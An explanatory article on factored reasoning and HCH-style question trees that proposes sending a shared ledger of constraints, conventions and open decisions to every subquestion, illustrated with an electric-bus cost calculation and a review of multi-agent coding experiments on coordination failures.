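# Sharing a list of assumptions with every subquestion in factored reasoning

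## Why do separately answered subquestions contradict each other?

Factored reasoning, or factored cognition, means splitting a hard question into smaller ones, giving each to a separate worker who knows little about the rest, and combining the answers. The workers can be people or AI models. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a non-profit that studied the method, illustrates it with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and may give up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but runs so fast that its answer appears at once. Every copy can have 100 assistants of its own, as can each of those assistants, and so on. With two layers of assistants, this adds up to about 2,500 hours of work, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

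The result is a tree with the root question, the one somebody wants answered, at the top. Each node is a worker with one question, and a branch is a subquestion together with everything below it. In the merge step, a parent node combines the answers from the nodes below it into an answer to its own question.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method for training AI based on this pattern. A person receives a question, poses subquestions one at a time to copies of the model, and answers the original question after a fixed number of rounds. The model then trains on the answers that the person and the copies reached together, which makes the copies somewhat better helpers next time. In the paper's experiments, a hand-written algorithm stood in for the person, and the questions were small puzzles, such as finding the shortest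 path through a graph. The copies work independently by design. The network handled subquestions in batches, and the designers left out connections that would have let one question in a batch influence another, because the questions "ought to be independent".

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised version of factored reasoning. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Nobody could build this, but Paul Christiano thought it was the best precise definition he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", and real systems can try to approximate it.

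In the comments under the post, a reader named Vaniver described how such a tree could make progress. Hugh wants to prove a conjecture and sees that lemmas A, B and C would let him do it, so he asks for each one separately. The copy of Hugh that receives lemma A either proves it or splits it again. Messages travel up and down the tree, mostly when a copy starts or finishes work, and rarely sideways. Vaniver noted that the tree could end up proving the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. Repeating a proof only wastes work, since two correct proofs of a lemma agree, but copies that separately estimate or judge the same thing may reach different answers.

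### Why each worker sees so little

Workers see only a small part of the problem by design. In Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, each worker is available for 15 minutes and then leaves for good, so no one can build up background on it. A typical task is to think of one way the first step of a plan could go wrong. Ought treats each worker as a function that takes in text, returns text, and keeps no memory between calls.

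Machine learning is the main reason for answering subquestions separately, with little context. Nobody has a collection of correct answers to questions like how to invest $100,000 to do the most good, so a model can't learn from them. But people can record the small, explicit steps they take with little context, and a model can learn to imitate those. It is an open question whether enough of these steps can produce a good answer on any topic, and Ought itself thought the strongest form of the claim that they can was probably false.

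Small tasks are also easy to check. A local check means judging one step using only its inputs and output. Ought's later primer, also titled *Factored Cognition*, links the method to this kind of direct supervision of reasoning steps, rather than of final results. Local checks are possible because each node, and each check on a node, needs only a little context. This property, called locality, lets a tree grow very large while every check stays short. Christiano also argues, on security grounds, that a worker who reads only short messages is harder to manipulate.

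Small tasks also take little compute to repeat. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a language model solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to the model handled one move, and the system kept sampling answers for that move until one led all others by three votes. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), then the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). At an error rate of one in a thousand and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves if the errors are independent. This method depends on tiny tasks. If each call had to produce a run of *m* moves, the expected compute needed for the same reliability would grow exponentially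 with *m*, because long runs are rarely entirely correct.

Working programmers use a looser version of the same arrangement. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), a main agent gives narrow tasks to subagents and then consolidates their results. Each subagent starts with only its own task in its context.

### The electric bus

Suppose a city wants to know whether an electric bus that costs $220,000 more than a diesel one would pay for itself over 12 years. The root node asks one worker how much the electric bus would save on fuel in that time, and another how much it would save on maintenance. The fuel worker estimates $16,000 a year and the maintenance worker $8,000 a year.

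Each of them now has to convert a yearly figure into a 12-year total, and there are two reasonable ways to do it. One is to multiply by 12. The other is to discount, which means counting later money for less because money in hand today could earn interest in the meantime. At 5% a year, a dollar received in a year counts as about 95 cents. A dollar received at the end of every year for 12 years counts as $8.863 in total, and 8.863 is called the annuity factor. Neither subquestion specifies which method to use.

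| Fuel worker | Maintenance worker | Fuel savings | Maintenance savings | Net of the extra $220,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multiplies by 12 | multiplies by 12 | $192,000 | $96,000 | gain of $68,000 |
| discounts at 5% | discounts at 5% | $141,800 | $70,900 | loss of $7,300 |
| multiplies by 12 | discounts at 5% | $192,000 | $70,900 | gain of $42,900 |
| discounts at 5% | multiplies by 12 | $141,800 | $96,000 | gain of $17,800 |

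Suppose that only the maintenance worker discounts. The city then hears that the bus comes out about $42,900 ahead, which is the answer under neither method. It is tempting to see this figure as a compromise between the two, but it rests on the idea that a dollar saved on diesel in year ten is worth more than a dollar saved on brake pads in the same year. (One could defend different rates for savings that carry different risks. Nobody in this tree has done so.)

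Each step passes a local check. The fuel worker had to find 12 years of fuel savings, and 12 times $16,000 is $192,000. The maintenance worker multiplied $8,000 by the right annuity factor for 5% and 12 years. The root node correctly added $192,000 to $70,900 and subtracted $220,000. A checker who looked at any one of these steps would be right to approve it. The mistake is that the maintenance branch discounts future amounts and the fuel branch doesn't, which a checker can find only by comparing the two.

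Voting of the kind that Meyerson and colleagues used would not catch this contradiction either. A model asked the fuel question twenty times might use simple multiplication every time. Asked the maintenance question twenty times, it might apply discounting every time, perhaps because the wording suggested accounting practice. Both votes would be unanimous, but the two answers would still rest on different methods, because repeating a question removes only random errors within a node.

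The parent can sometimes notice a contradiction. In the puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used, the parent returned a question mark whenever the answers from below were inconsistent or inconclusive. To find the shortest path between two points, for instance, it asked for the first stop and then tested whether that stop was next to the starting point. This worked because the parent could look up the fact that would expose a bad answer. But a parent could not see a conflict between $192,000 and $70,900 from the figures alone. It would have to receive the method along with each number and think to compare the methods. Even this might fail in a deeper tree, because the numbers that reach the root may have been summed over several merge steps since the worker chose to discount.

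*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the general condition for an unresolved dependency between two workers' subtasks, φᵢ and φⱼ. The condition is I(φᵢ; φⱼ | obsᵢ) > 0, where I is mutual information and obsᵢ is everything the first worker can see. This means that facts about the second subtask would tell the first worker something about its own subtask that it can't learn from what it sees. Such a dependency can be harmless, but parallel work can lose quality when two situations look identical to a worker and need different answers because the other subtask differs. For example, the maintenance worker's subquestion reads the same whether or not the fuel worker discounts, but the answer that fits is $70,900 in one case and $96,000 in the other.

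To show how people might break up a real problem, Christiano and colleagues sketched a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. Under total cost, one subquestion is to compare maintenance costs over time. A separate subquestion at the same level is to decide how to trade off immediate costs against distant ones, considering factors such as interest rates and the city's own time preferences. The maintenance comparison depends on the answer to this second subquestion. Their method allows subquestions to be answered one after another, so a careful person could settle the trade-off first and write the result into the maintenance question, but only if they saw the dependency before asking.

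Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes the same problem in software. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan argues that an agent's actions carry implicit decisions, and that agents that do not share them will make conflicting ones. In Yan's hypothetical example, agents are building a clone of the game Flappy Bird, and one makes a background that looks like Mario's world while another draws a bird from a different game. Yan's company had already committed to single agents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case, in which one agent's code returned file permissions as an integer while another agent's tests expected text such as "755", though missing agreements of this sort made up only 5 of the 804 failures it catalogued. A test run exposed that mismatch, but the city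 can test its $42,900 only by waiting 12 years.

### What the branches needed to share

Not everything that the two workers lacked is of the same nature, and the differences matter for what one can do about it.

A *global constraint* is a condition that the combined answer must meet but no single branch can guarantee. In the bus case, every cost must be counted exactly once. Diesel buses often need exhaust fluid, which a bookkeeper could file under fuel or maintenance. If both workers include it, the total counts it twice, and if each leaves it to the other, the total omits it. Neither worker can detect either error by rereading only their own work.

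A *convention* is a choice among acceptable options that matters only because all branches must make the same one. The workers could state future savings in today's prices or in each future year's prices, including inflation. Both give the same net figure if everyone uses the same kind of prices and the discount rate matches it.

The discount rate is better described as an *open decision*, a choice that nobody has made yet but that is known to affect several branches, than as a convention. Agreement between workers would not be enough to settle it. The bus pays for itself only at rates below about 4.4%, so two workers who both happened to pick 5% would produce a coherent sum, but they would also have made the city's decision for it without saying so. Once the city has chosen a rate, the workers can follow it as they would a convention. Until then, a worker who knows that the question is open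 can, for example, report $8,000 a year and leave the discounting to the parent.

Meyerson and colleagues divided the work on their puzzle very finely, but still put the same overall strategy into the prompt for every move. The proposed remedy extends that practice by writing the constraints, conventions and open decisions into one list, an assumption ledger, and sending it to every node along with its subquestion. Designers tend to call this list a specification, a contract or shared context. The drawback is that every worker and checker then has more to read, much of it about other parts of the tree, which reduces the locality that made the small tasks easy to train on, check and repeat.

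## What goes into a shared list of assumptions, and how is it sent out?

An entry in the ledger has to hold more than the assumption itself. A maintenance worker who reads "count exhaust fluid as fuel" also needs to know whether anyone has settled this, which branches it covers, and how to refer to it in an answer. One workable format has seven fields:

- an identifier, such as A2, for workers to cite
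- the statement, in a sentence or two
- the kind of entry: global constraint, convention or open decision
- the scope, meaning the branches to which it applies
- the status: proposed, adopted, open or withdrawn
- the reason for it
- a version number, which goes up whenever the entry changes

Software teams have long kept similar notes, called architecture decision records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes each record as a short document that gives the context of a decision, the decision itself, its status and its consequences. Teams keep superseded records rather than deleting them. The format has no field for scope, but a ledger needs one because a worker in a tree of subquestions can't ask a colleague what a decision applies to, as someone in an office can. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), AI agents post their findings to a common log and state the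 scope and evidence for each one, so that other agents can judge whether it applies to their work.

The reason field is worth including. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that research programmers keep a file of their decisions and the alternatives they considered, because neither the code nor its tests can show why somebody chose one design over another. In a tree, the reason also helps workers with cases that the statement doesn't cover. For example, if exhaust fluid counts as fuel because the depot buys it with the diesel, a worker can guess how to classify a diesel additive.

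A ledger for the electric bus might look like this:

| ID | Statement | Kind | Scope | Status | Reason | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Count every running cost in exactly one branch | global constraint | all | adopted | No branch can detect a double count or a gap alone | 1 |
| A2 | Count diesel exhaust fluid as fuel | convention | fuel, maintenance | adopted | The depot buys it along with the diesel | 1 |
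| A3 | State all amounts in today's prices | convention | all | adopted | Nobody then has to forecast inflation | 1 |
| A4 | Discount rate not chosen: report yearly savings and leave discounting to the root | open decision | all | open | The city has to choose, and the result depends on it | 1 |
| A5 | The bus will run the downtown route, 40,000 miles a year | open decision | fuel, maintenance | proposed | The city's likeliest choice of route | 1 |
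| A6 | Count a replacement battery as maintenance | convention | maintenance | withdrawn | The warranty covers the battery for all 12 years | 2 |

A4 and A5 are both open decisions. The workers leave the discount rate alone but use the downtown route as a working assumption. A6 stays on the list after it is withdrawn so that a maintenance worker who thinks of the battery can see that someone has already dealt with it.

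### From the parent to the branches and back

The parent first writes the subquestions, then looks for choices that affect more than one of them. To decide which ones to list, the parent can check whether two sensible workers could choose differently and whether the difference would matter when it combines their answers.

The parent then settles what it can decide immediately, including conventions such as A2 and A3, but A4 is for the city to decide.

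Next, the parent attaches the whole list to every subquestion, and any child that splits its question again passes the list on unchanged. Programming teams already do something like this with rule files that coding agents load at the start of each session. In *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) separate these standing rules from the specification of a particular task. They argue that an agent needs both, because with only the task specification it writes code that works but doesn't fit the rest of the system. In their made-up example, a company has decided to store all times in UTC, the world's reference time, but has recorded this only in a wiki that the agent never sees. The agent uses the server's local time instead. Its tests pass because the test machines run on UTC, and the error turns up months later in the accounts.

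Finally, each branch returns its answer with the identifiers and versions of the entries it used, plus any new choice it had to make. The fuel worker might return $16,000 a year, cite A1 to A5, and add that this figure includes servicing the charger at the depot. The maintenance worker might return $8,000 a year and not mention the charger. The parent can see that both used today's prices and neither discounted. It can also see that both branches might have counted charger servicing, and check with the maintenance worker before adding the figures.

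An empty list of new choices is hard to interpret because the worker may have made no new choices or may have failed to notice them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed the work of computer-operating agents through an interface that showed the agent's assumptions. Two participants suspected that details were missing when the interface listed few assumptions or none, and three disagreed with some of the listed assumptions and would have changed them. A worker may also cite an entry without following it, so someone still has to compare the answer with the entry.

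### Choices that nobody notices

The first step is the hardest, because a choice that nobody notices never gets onto the list. If the parent doesn't consider whether savings in different years need discounting, the ledger will have no A4 but still look complete, and the tree can produce the same meaningless $42,900 as before.

*AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks in which the goal, the background or the constraints were missing or vague. Without a clear goal, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, and some agents stopped to ask for what they needed. Without clear constraints, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. A missing constraint therefore tends to be harder to notice than a vague goal, because the agent usually still finishes the task but breaks a rule.

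*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer it. It may therefore help to check each subquestion for ambiguity as a separate task, before anyone answers it, by asking how two people might read it differently.

*GADR* (2026) gives a rough idea of how complete such a search would be. An AI agent read transcripts of five software meetings and recorded the design decisions. It captured about 18 of the 23 decisions that senior developers listed from the same transcripts. It did best where the speakers had stated a decision outright, and tended to miss finer points such as how to spread load between servers. The parent in a tree has a harder job, because nobody has yet stated the choices.

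Two other projects suggest ways to expose hidden choices. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) used AI agents to prove that the core of an operating system works correctly. The agents made so many unstated assumptions that nobody could review them all, and a bad one could stall the work without any visible cause. Starting a fresh agent and asking it to explain the state of the project, the problems and its plan often exposed the assumption that was blocking a proof. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave AI analysts the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate, but varied the model and the wording of the prompt. The analysts differed in which variables they included, which kind of regression they ran and how they calculated the uncertainty. A parent could vary the model and prompt in the same way on a few subquestions and treat every difference in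 method as a candidate for the ledger. Repeating one prompt to one model would be less useful, since the bus workers could each give the same answer every time and still disagree with each other.

### What to do about an open decision

Once a decision is on the list, the parent has four options. The tidiest is to settle it before sending out any work. For example, the city picks a discount rate and every branch uses it. This takes time and someone's attention, which may be wasted. If the bus lost money at every plausible rate, the city didn't need to discuss which one to use.

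Díaz and colleagues describe a way to keep such requests short. In another of their invented examples, an agent is building a list of refunds. The specification requires it to split the list into pages but doesn't name a method, and the existing code uses two. The agent stops, describes both methods and where the code uses each, and explains which one suits refunds better. An engineer replies in one line, and the team stores the reply with the specification for the next agent.

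Another option is to adopt a provisional default, such as the downtown route in A5. Work can start at once, but if the city picks a different route, every answer that relied on A5 needs rechecking. The identifiers that workers returned make those answers easy to find. People may also forget that the default was provisional. The agent in *GADR* made this error when it recorded some tentative discussions as accepted decisions. A default should keep the status "proposed" until someone with the authority to adopt it does so.

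The parent can also run the branches under each option. This shows directly whether a decision matters, but *k* decisions with two options each require 2^*k* versions of the tree, which is 8 for three decisions and 1,024 for ten. The scope field reduces this work a little. If only two of five open decisions affect the fuel branch, that branch needs 4 versions rather than 32, though the root may still have 32 combinations to work out.

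Sampling combinations of open decisions takes less work than trying them all. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers at Stanford had AI agents try a range of plausible ways to analyse a dataset and log each one. They used the log to estimate the probability that a plausible analysis would support a claim at least as extreme as the published one. A tree of subquestions could similarly sample combinations, but it might miss the one that changes the answer.

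The last option is to return an answer conditional on the decision. A4 works this way. The root adds up the yearly savings and can write the net result as $24,000 times the annuity factor, minus $220,000. At a discount rate of 3%, for example, the bus gains about $18,900. The city may only have to agree on whether the rate is above or below the break-even rate of about 4.4%.

This takes little work because the rate enters the sum in one place. Suppose instead that the city has not decided whether to charge its buses overnight at the depot or at stops along the route. The fuel worker would have to estimate two different systems and give a separate answer for each. Every later merge step would have to include both answers, and every checker would have to follow both.

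### Notes for isolated agents: the tensor-network project

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes how AI agents translated a theorem from quantum physics and its proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The core of the result is about 62,000 lines long. An orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work, typically sent out three to five sub-agents at a time, each with its own files to edit. A sub-agent could not see the orchestrator's conversation. It started with only its instructions, its files and any notes the orchestrator attached.

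These notes could include a style guide, a memo from a cheaper "scout" agent that had searched Lean's library for useful results, and a list of statements already known to be false, with a counterexample for each. Such a list might include, for example, the agents' mistaken assumption that a certain sum of powers approaches a nonzero limit. With two terms, +1 and −1, the sum is 2 for every even power and 0 for every odd one, so it has no limit. Recording this in a line or two can save every later agent from trying the same route.

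By the end, the project had about 450 files of notes, far too many to send to everyone. The team pinned at most ten files of lasting guidance and instructed every agent to consult them at the start of a session. The orchestrator picked other notes to suit the task. The team also recorded conventions in a 150-page "blueprint", a readable account of the definitions and theorems. It stated a theorem once, in one notation, when the physics literature used several.

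The agents still made an assumption that was not on the list. In this theory, one can normalise a certain operator in either of two ways. Both are acceptable, so the choice is a convention, but in general one cannot impose both at once. Early on, the agents assumed both. Lean accepted the resulting proofs because they were valid, but the theorem they proved covered a much smaller class of cases than the one the physicists wanted. By the time this was discovered, many later results depended on the extra assumption, and the agents had to reorganise them.

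The human supervisor reviewed the blueprint six times and found between 10 and 30 issues each time, mostly missing hypotheses, mismatched definitions and claims that were too general. The project shows that isolated agents can complete a very large job using attached notes, provided that someone keeps checking what the notes have left out. It was a single project and not a controlled comparison, so we can't tell from it how much the notes helped.

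### Proposals and decisions: the consensus layer

Lu and colleagues relied on a supervisor to catch bad assumptions. *Position* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes building that authority into the record. In its example, a team tells its coding agents to make slow tools "asynchronous" without breaking the assistants that already use them. One agent makes the tool return a job number to check later. A second changes how the call looks but still makes the caller wait, and a third expects the tool to send a message when it finishes. Each change passes its own tests, but the parts no longer work together because nobody decided when a call counts as complete.

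Their remedy is a "consensus layer", a shared record of a project's commitments that keeps proposals separate from decisions. A proposal identifies the version of the record it starts from, the reading of the request it adopts, the changes it would make and any conflicts it leaves unresolved. A decision records who ruled on the proposal, by what authority and why. The commitments change only when a proposal has an approving decision. Rejected proposals stay on file. "Consensus" here means whatever the authorised people have approved, whether or not the agents agree with it.

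In the bus example, this would let the maintenance worker propose a rate of 5% but not adopt it, and A4 would stay open until the city decided. Each commitment has most of the fields in the bus ledger, including an identifier, type, scope, status and version numbers, along with links to the code that carries it out. The decision records contain the reasons for the commitments.

Wang and colleagues built a working version and tested the format on ten experienced programmers and researchers. Each participant judged proposed changes using the same facts in three layouts: loose fragments from the sources, a ledger, and a ledger with an added index of connections. They scored 18 out of 20 with the fragments and 20 out of 20 with each of the others. Both lost points came from one person who misread a label but reasoned correctly, so the cases were too easy to show whether a ledger helps. After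 three days of using the full system on their own projects, all ten agreed that it made intentions clearer than their usual coding tool did, but none agreed that it took less mental effort. The ledger was also about 40% longer than the fragments.

### The cost of sending everything to everyone

That extra length matters more when every node receives it. A tree with five children per node and four levels below the root has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 nodes. Language models read text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. If each question takes 300 tokens, the questions total 234,300 tokens. A ledger about twice as long as the one for the bus might take 600 tokens, and copying it to every node adds 468,600. This triples the total input, not counting any answers passed back up.

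In money, this need not be much. Providers offer prompt caching, which means that they save the work of processing the opening part of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide for developers, gives prices for Claude Fable 5.2 of $8 per million tokens of ordinary input, $10 for writing to the cache and $0.20 for reading from it. With one write and 780 reads, the costs are:

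| | Tokens read | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 234,300 | $1.87 |
| Ledger, without caching | 468,600 | $3.75 |
| Ledger, with caching | 468,600 | $0.10 |

To get the lower price, the designer has to put the ledger before the question and keep its text identical everywhere. Nodes that start at the same time as the first one don't get the discount, because the saved copy becomes available only once the first response has begun. Savings on whole jobs are smaller, presumably because much of their text is new. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% on long agent tasks across three providers.

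OpenAI's recent models can cache a prompt's opening only if it is at least 1,024 tokens long, so a 600-token ledger is too short by itself. OpenAI suggests adding useful material to openings that fall short. At its usual rates, a ledger padded to 1,024 tokens would cost about a sixth as much across the tree as the uncached 600-token ledger, even though each node would process 424 more tokens.

Caching lowers the price but doesn't reduce the amount of text in each node's context. OpenAI explains that the cache stores the states the model computed from the opening text, and the model still refers back to them as it processes the question and writes its answer. Each node in the example has 900 tokens in its context instead of 300, which is one reason to consider sending only the relevant entries.

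Human workers also have to read the ledger in full. At 600 tokens, or about 450 words, this takes each worker roughly two of the 15 minutes that Ought allows, or about 26 hours over the whole tree. Checkers need the ledger too, to judge whether an answer follows it, so checking every node once adds another 468,600 tokens.

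## Do branches that share a specification produce answers that fit together?

The extra reading is worthwhile only if workers who share a list give answers that fit together better. Nearly all the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can combine the pieces, run the result and count the tests it passes.

### Lists, dictionaries and four levels of detail

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave pairs of AI agents 51 small tasks. Each task was to write a class, a unit of code that stores data and has functions, called methods, for working with it. One agent wrote the odd-numbered methods and the other wrote the even-numbered ones, and neither could see the other's work. Chacón Sartori then copied the methods into one class and ran the task's tests.

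The methods work together only if they use the same structure for the class's data. Suppose one agent keeps student records in an ordered list and the other expects a dictionary, which stores each record under a key such as the student's name. The combined class will usually crash. To provoke such clashes, Chacón Sartori told one agent always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries. Neither agent could see the constructor, the few lines that set up the class's data. For comparison, a single agent that could see the constructor wrote the whole class, with no instruction to prefer either structure.

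The agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4, worked from specifications at four levels of detail. The table gives the average share of tests passed.

| Specification | Two agents | One agent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 58.2% | 88.6% | 30 |
| Full descriptions without examples | 43.0% | 77.8% | 35 |
| Simplified descriptions that don't name data structures | 36.5% | 66.0% | 30 |
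| Method names and inputs only | 24.6% | 55.8% | 31 |

A fuller specification more than doubled the pair's score. Both agents used a list, regardless of their instructions, when a description mentioned adding to "the job_listings list", but each followed its own preference when the description mentioned only publishing positions.

But the lone agent, which had no partner to coordinate with, gained almost as much from the extra detail as the pair did (33 points against 34). Much of the benefit therefore probably came from learning what the class should do, which helps any worker. The detail also removed some disagreements. A program that compared the two agents' code found 1.6 conflicts per task with the barest specification and 1.0 with the fullest.

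Worked examples seem to have helped the pair more than the lone agent, adding 15 points to the pair's score and 11 to the lone agent's. When Chacón Sartori repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, they added 24 points for the pair and again 11 for the lone agent. An example can show the exact form of a stored record, which a description may leave open. A ledger entry could include an example for the same reason. In the bus ledger, A4 might add "for example, $8,000 a year, not $96,000".

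### How much of the gap comes from hidden information?

The comparison was unfair to the pair, since only the lone agent saw the constructor. Chacón Sartori therefore ran 50 tasks with the constructor shown to everyone and again with it hidden from everyone. These are the averages over all four levels of detail:

| | Constructor shown | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
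| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor lowered the lone agent's score by about 11 points and the pair's by about 15. Dividing the work lowered scores by about 16 points when the agents could see the constructor and about 20 when they couldn't. Chacón Sartori calls the first effect information asymmetry and the second coordination cost, and concludes that the second is larger.

The constructor is the closest thing in this experiment to a ledger entry, because it settles a convention in a line or two and goes to both branches. Sending it raised the pair's pass rate by only about four points more than it raised the lone agent's. Even with the constructor and the fullest specification, the pair passed 70.8% of tests, compared with 88.4% for the lone agent.

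Chacón Sartori argues that the remaining gap comes from working independently, not from the artificial preferences. The experiment can't establish this. Only the paired agents had instructions to use lists or dictionaries, and those instructions were still in place when they often conflicted with a constructor the agents also had to keep. The pair also ran at a setting that makes a model's output more random. The experiment didn't include a pair without preferences, which would have shown how much of the 16 points comes from dividing the work.

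### Giving the specification to the merge step

A further experiment tested whether merging could fix incompatible work. On 53 tasks, the two agents again had opposite preferences and saw only method names and inputs. A third agent, the merger, received both pieces of code and combined them into a single class. Some mergers also received the full specification, a report listing the conflicts between the two pieces, or both.

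| What the merger received with the code | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Method names and inputs | 52.7% |
| Method names and inputs, conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification, conflict report | 82.3% |

Conflict reports did not improve results when the merger had the bare specification, and slightly worsened them when it had the full one. A report might note that one agent stored students in a list and the other in a dictionary, without showing which the class needs. On one task, a class for student grades, the merger's code passed 14 of 31 tests when it had only the bare specification of names and inputs, and 2 when the conflict report was added. With the full specification it passed 30, the same as a lone agent's code.

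The score recovered to 88.9% because the merge step had the full specification. The branches did not have it, so this result does not show that branches with a shared specification produce answers that fit together. When both branches had the full specification, the score without any later repair was 58.2%.

The merger may not have needed the branches' work. A lone agent with the full specification passed 88.3% of tests on these tasks, almost exactly the merger's score. When the merger had only names and inputs, it scored 52.7%, close to the 55.8% that a lone agent had scored in the main experiment. The merger could rewrite any of the code, so it may have largely written the class again. A broadcast ledger would go to both the branches and the merge step, a combination that Chacón Sartori didn't test.

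Rewriting is practical for a class with a handful of methods. In a large tree, the parent can't redo everything below it, since the question was split to avoid that work. The parent can sometimes make a smaller repair, such as discounting the fuel savings itself if the worker reported the yearly figure along with the total. Another option is to leave a shared choice to the merge step from the beginning, as A4 does with the discount rate.

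The exact percentages may not carry over to less artificial disagreements or to other models, since both models tested were Anthropic's Claude models from 2025. Within those limits, the pattern was stable. The gap with Haiku 4.5 ranged from 26 to 39 points and barely changed over three runs.

### Pairs of tasks that interfere with each other

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied disagreements that arise from the work itself. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of programming tasks in real software projects. Each task makes sense on its own, and one careful programmer could satisfy both tasks in a pair.

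In 85 of the pairs, labelled contradictory, the tasks require incompatible changes to the same code. For example, one task tightens the rules for valid names in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, and the other adds an option to accept names containing dots. Both agents rewrite the same function, and copying the two versions together doesn't work. The other 70 pairs are complementary, meaning the two pieces have to share an interface. In one pair, one agent makes a security scanner recognise a kind of network switch, and the other agent uses the recognised device to choose the right software labels.

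The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. They ran three models with downloadable weights on all 155 pairs, using each model in two coding tools. A run succeeded only if the combined code passed all the tests for the pair.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
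|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Orchestrator and two subagents | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, told that a peer exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel, free messaging | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, messaging at set points | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Parallel, messaging and the peer's full task | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

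Local checks can reveal little about whether answers fit together. In another condition, Mediratta and colleagues let unaware agents run the tests for their own task while working on the contradictory pairs. With Opus 4.8, each agent's code passed its own tests in 98% of cases, but the combined code passed both sets of tests in only 38%.

Telling agents that someone else was working in the same project made little difference. The ten-point rise for Opus 4.8 on contradictory pairs could easily be chance, and the open models didn't improve on those pairs at all. An entry that contains only the warning "another branch may also deal with this" might also make little difference, because it gives the worker nothing definite to do.

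The orchestrator is the closest of these arrangements to a parent node. It read both tasks, chose what to tell each subagent, and left all the coding to them. With Opus 4.8, it did not do significantly worse than one agent doing everything, although it used 58% more tokens on contradictory pairs and 18% more on complementary ones. The open models did significantly worse as orchestrators than as lone agents. The orchestrator's instructions may not be the only reason for the good results, since it could also run the subagents one after the other. When Mediratta and colleagues simply let a second agent start from the first agent's finished code, Opus 4.8 solved 54% of contradictory pairs and 77% of complementary ones.

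The last row of the table, which the researchers call the communication oracle, comes closest to a broadcast. Each agent received the other's task word for word, was told that both tasks had to work after the merge, and could exchange messages. On contradictory pairs, this worked far better than messaging alone, which reached 32% with Opus 4.8 in the best of four set-ups. On complementary pairs, the same messaging set-up reached 77%, and the rise to 83% with the oracle was not significant. Full knowledge of the other task therefore helped most when both agents needed to change the same thing. It also gave the agents much more information than a ledger would, since a ledger lists the choices that branches share but not all their work.

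### Why agreements did not hold

When agents had a message channel but neither had the other's task, they discussed the shared code in 88% of contradictory pairs and 76% of complementary ones. They reached a concrete agreement, such as a name, a data format or a decision about who would edit what, in 59% and 74% respectively. Runs with an agreement succeeded more often than runs without one (36% against 24% on contradictory pairs, and 75% against 57% on complementary ones), but many still failed.

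Timing explains part of this. Most agents sent a message before they began editing, but they checked for replies mainly at the start and end of their turn. About a third of messages went unread, and recipients read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. By the time an agent learned about a proposed interface, it had often written code for another one. Sending the ledger with the subquestion avoids this delay for choices the parent has already noticed, but workers would still learn late about choices other workers make along the way.

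Agents also failed while trying to keep their agreements. On contradictory pairs, 61% of runs with a concrete agreement still produced a merge conflict, where the merging software could not reconcile two edits to the same lines. The agents had agreed on what the code should do but not on who would write it. Both would implement the agreed design in the same function, with different variable names or a different order of imports. Sometimes each left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code.

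When each agent had the other's full task, the agents assigned an owner to the disputed code in 85% of contradictory conversations. Merge conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for those without one. The runs weren't randomly assigned to have an owner, so ownership may not account for the whole difference. In 15% of the runs, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, which wouldn't help divide a large question.

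This suggests that some ledger entries should state which branch is responsible for an item. A2 does this when it assigns exhaust fluid to the fuel branch. A1 rules out gaps and double counting but doesn't assign either worker a specific job.

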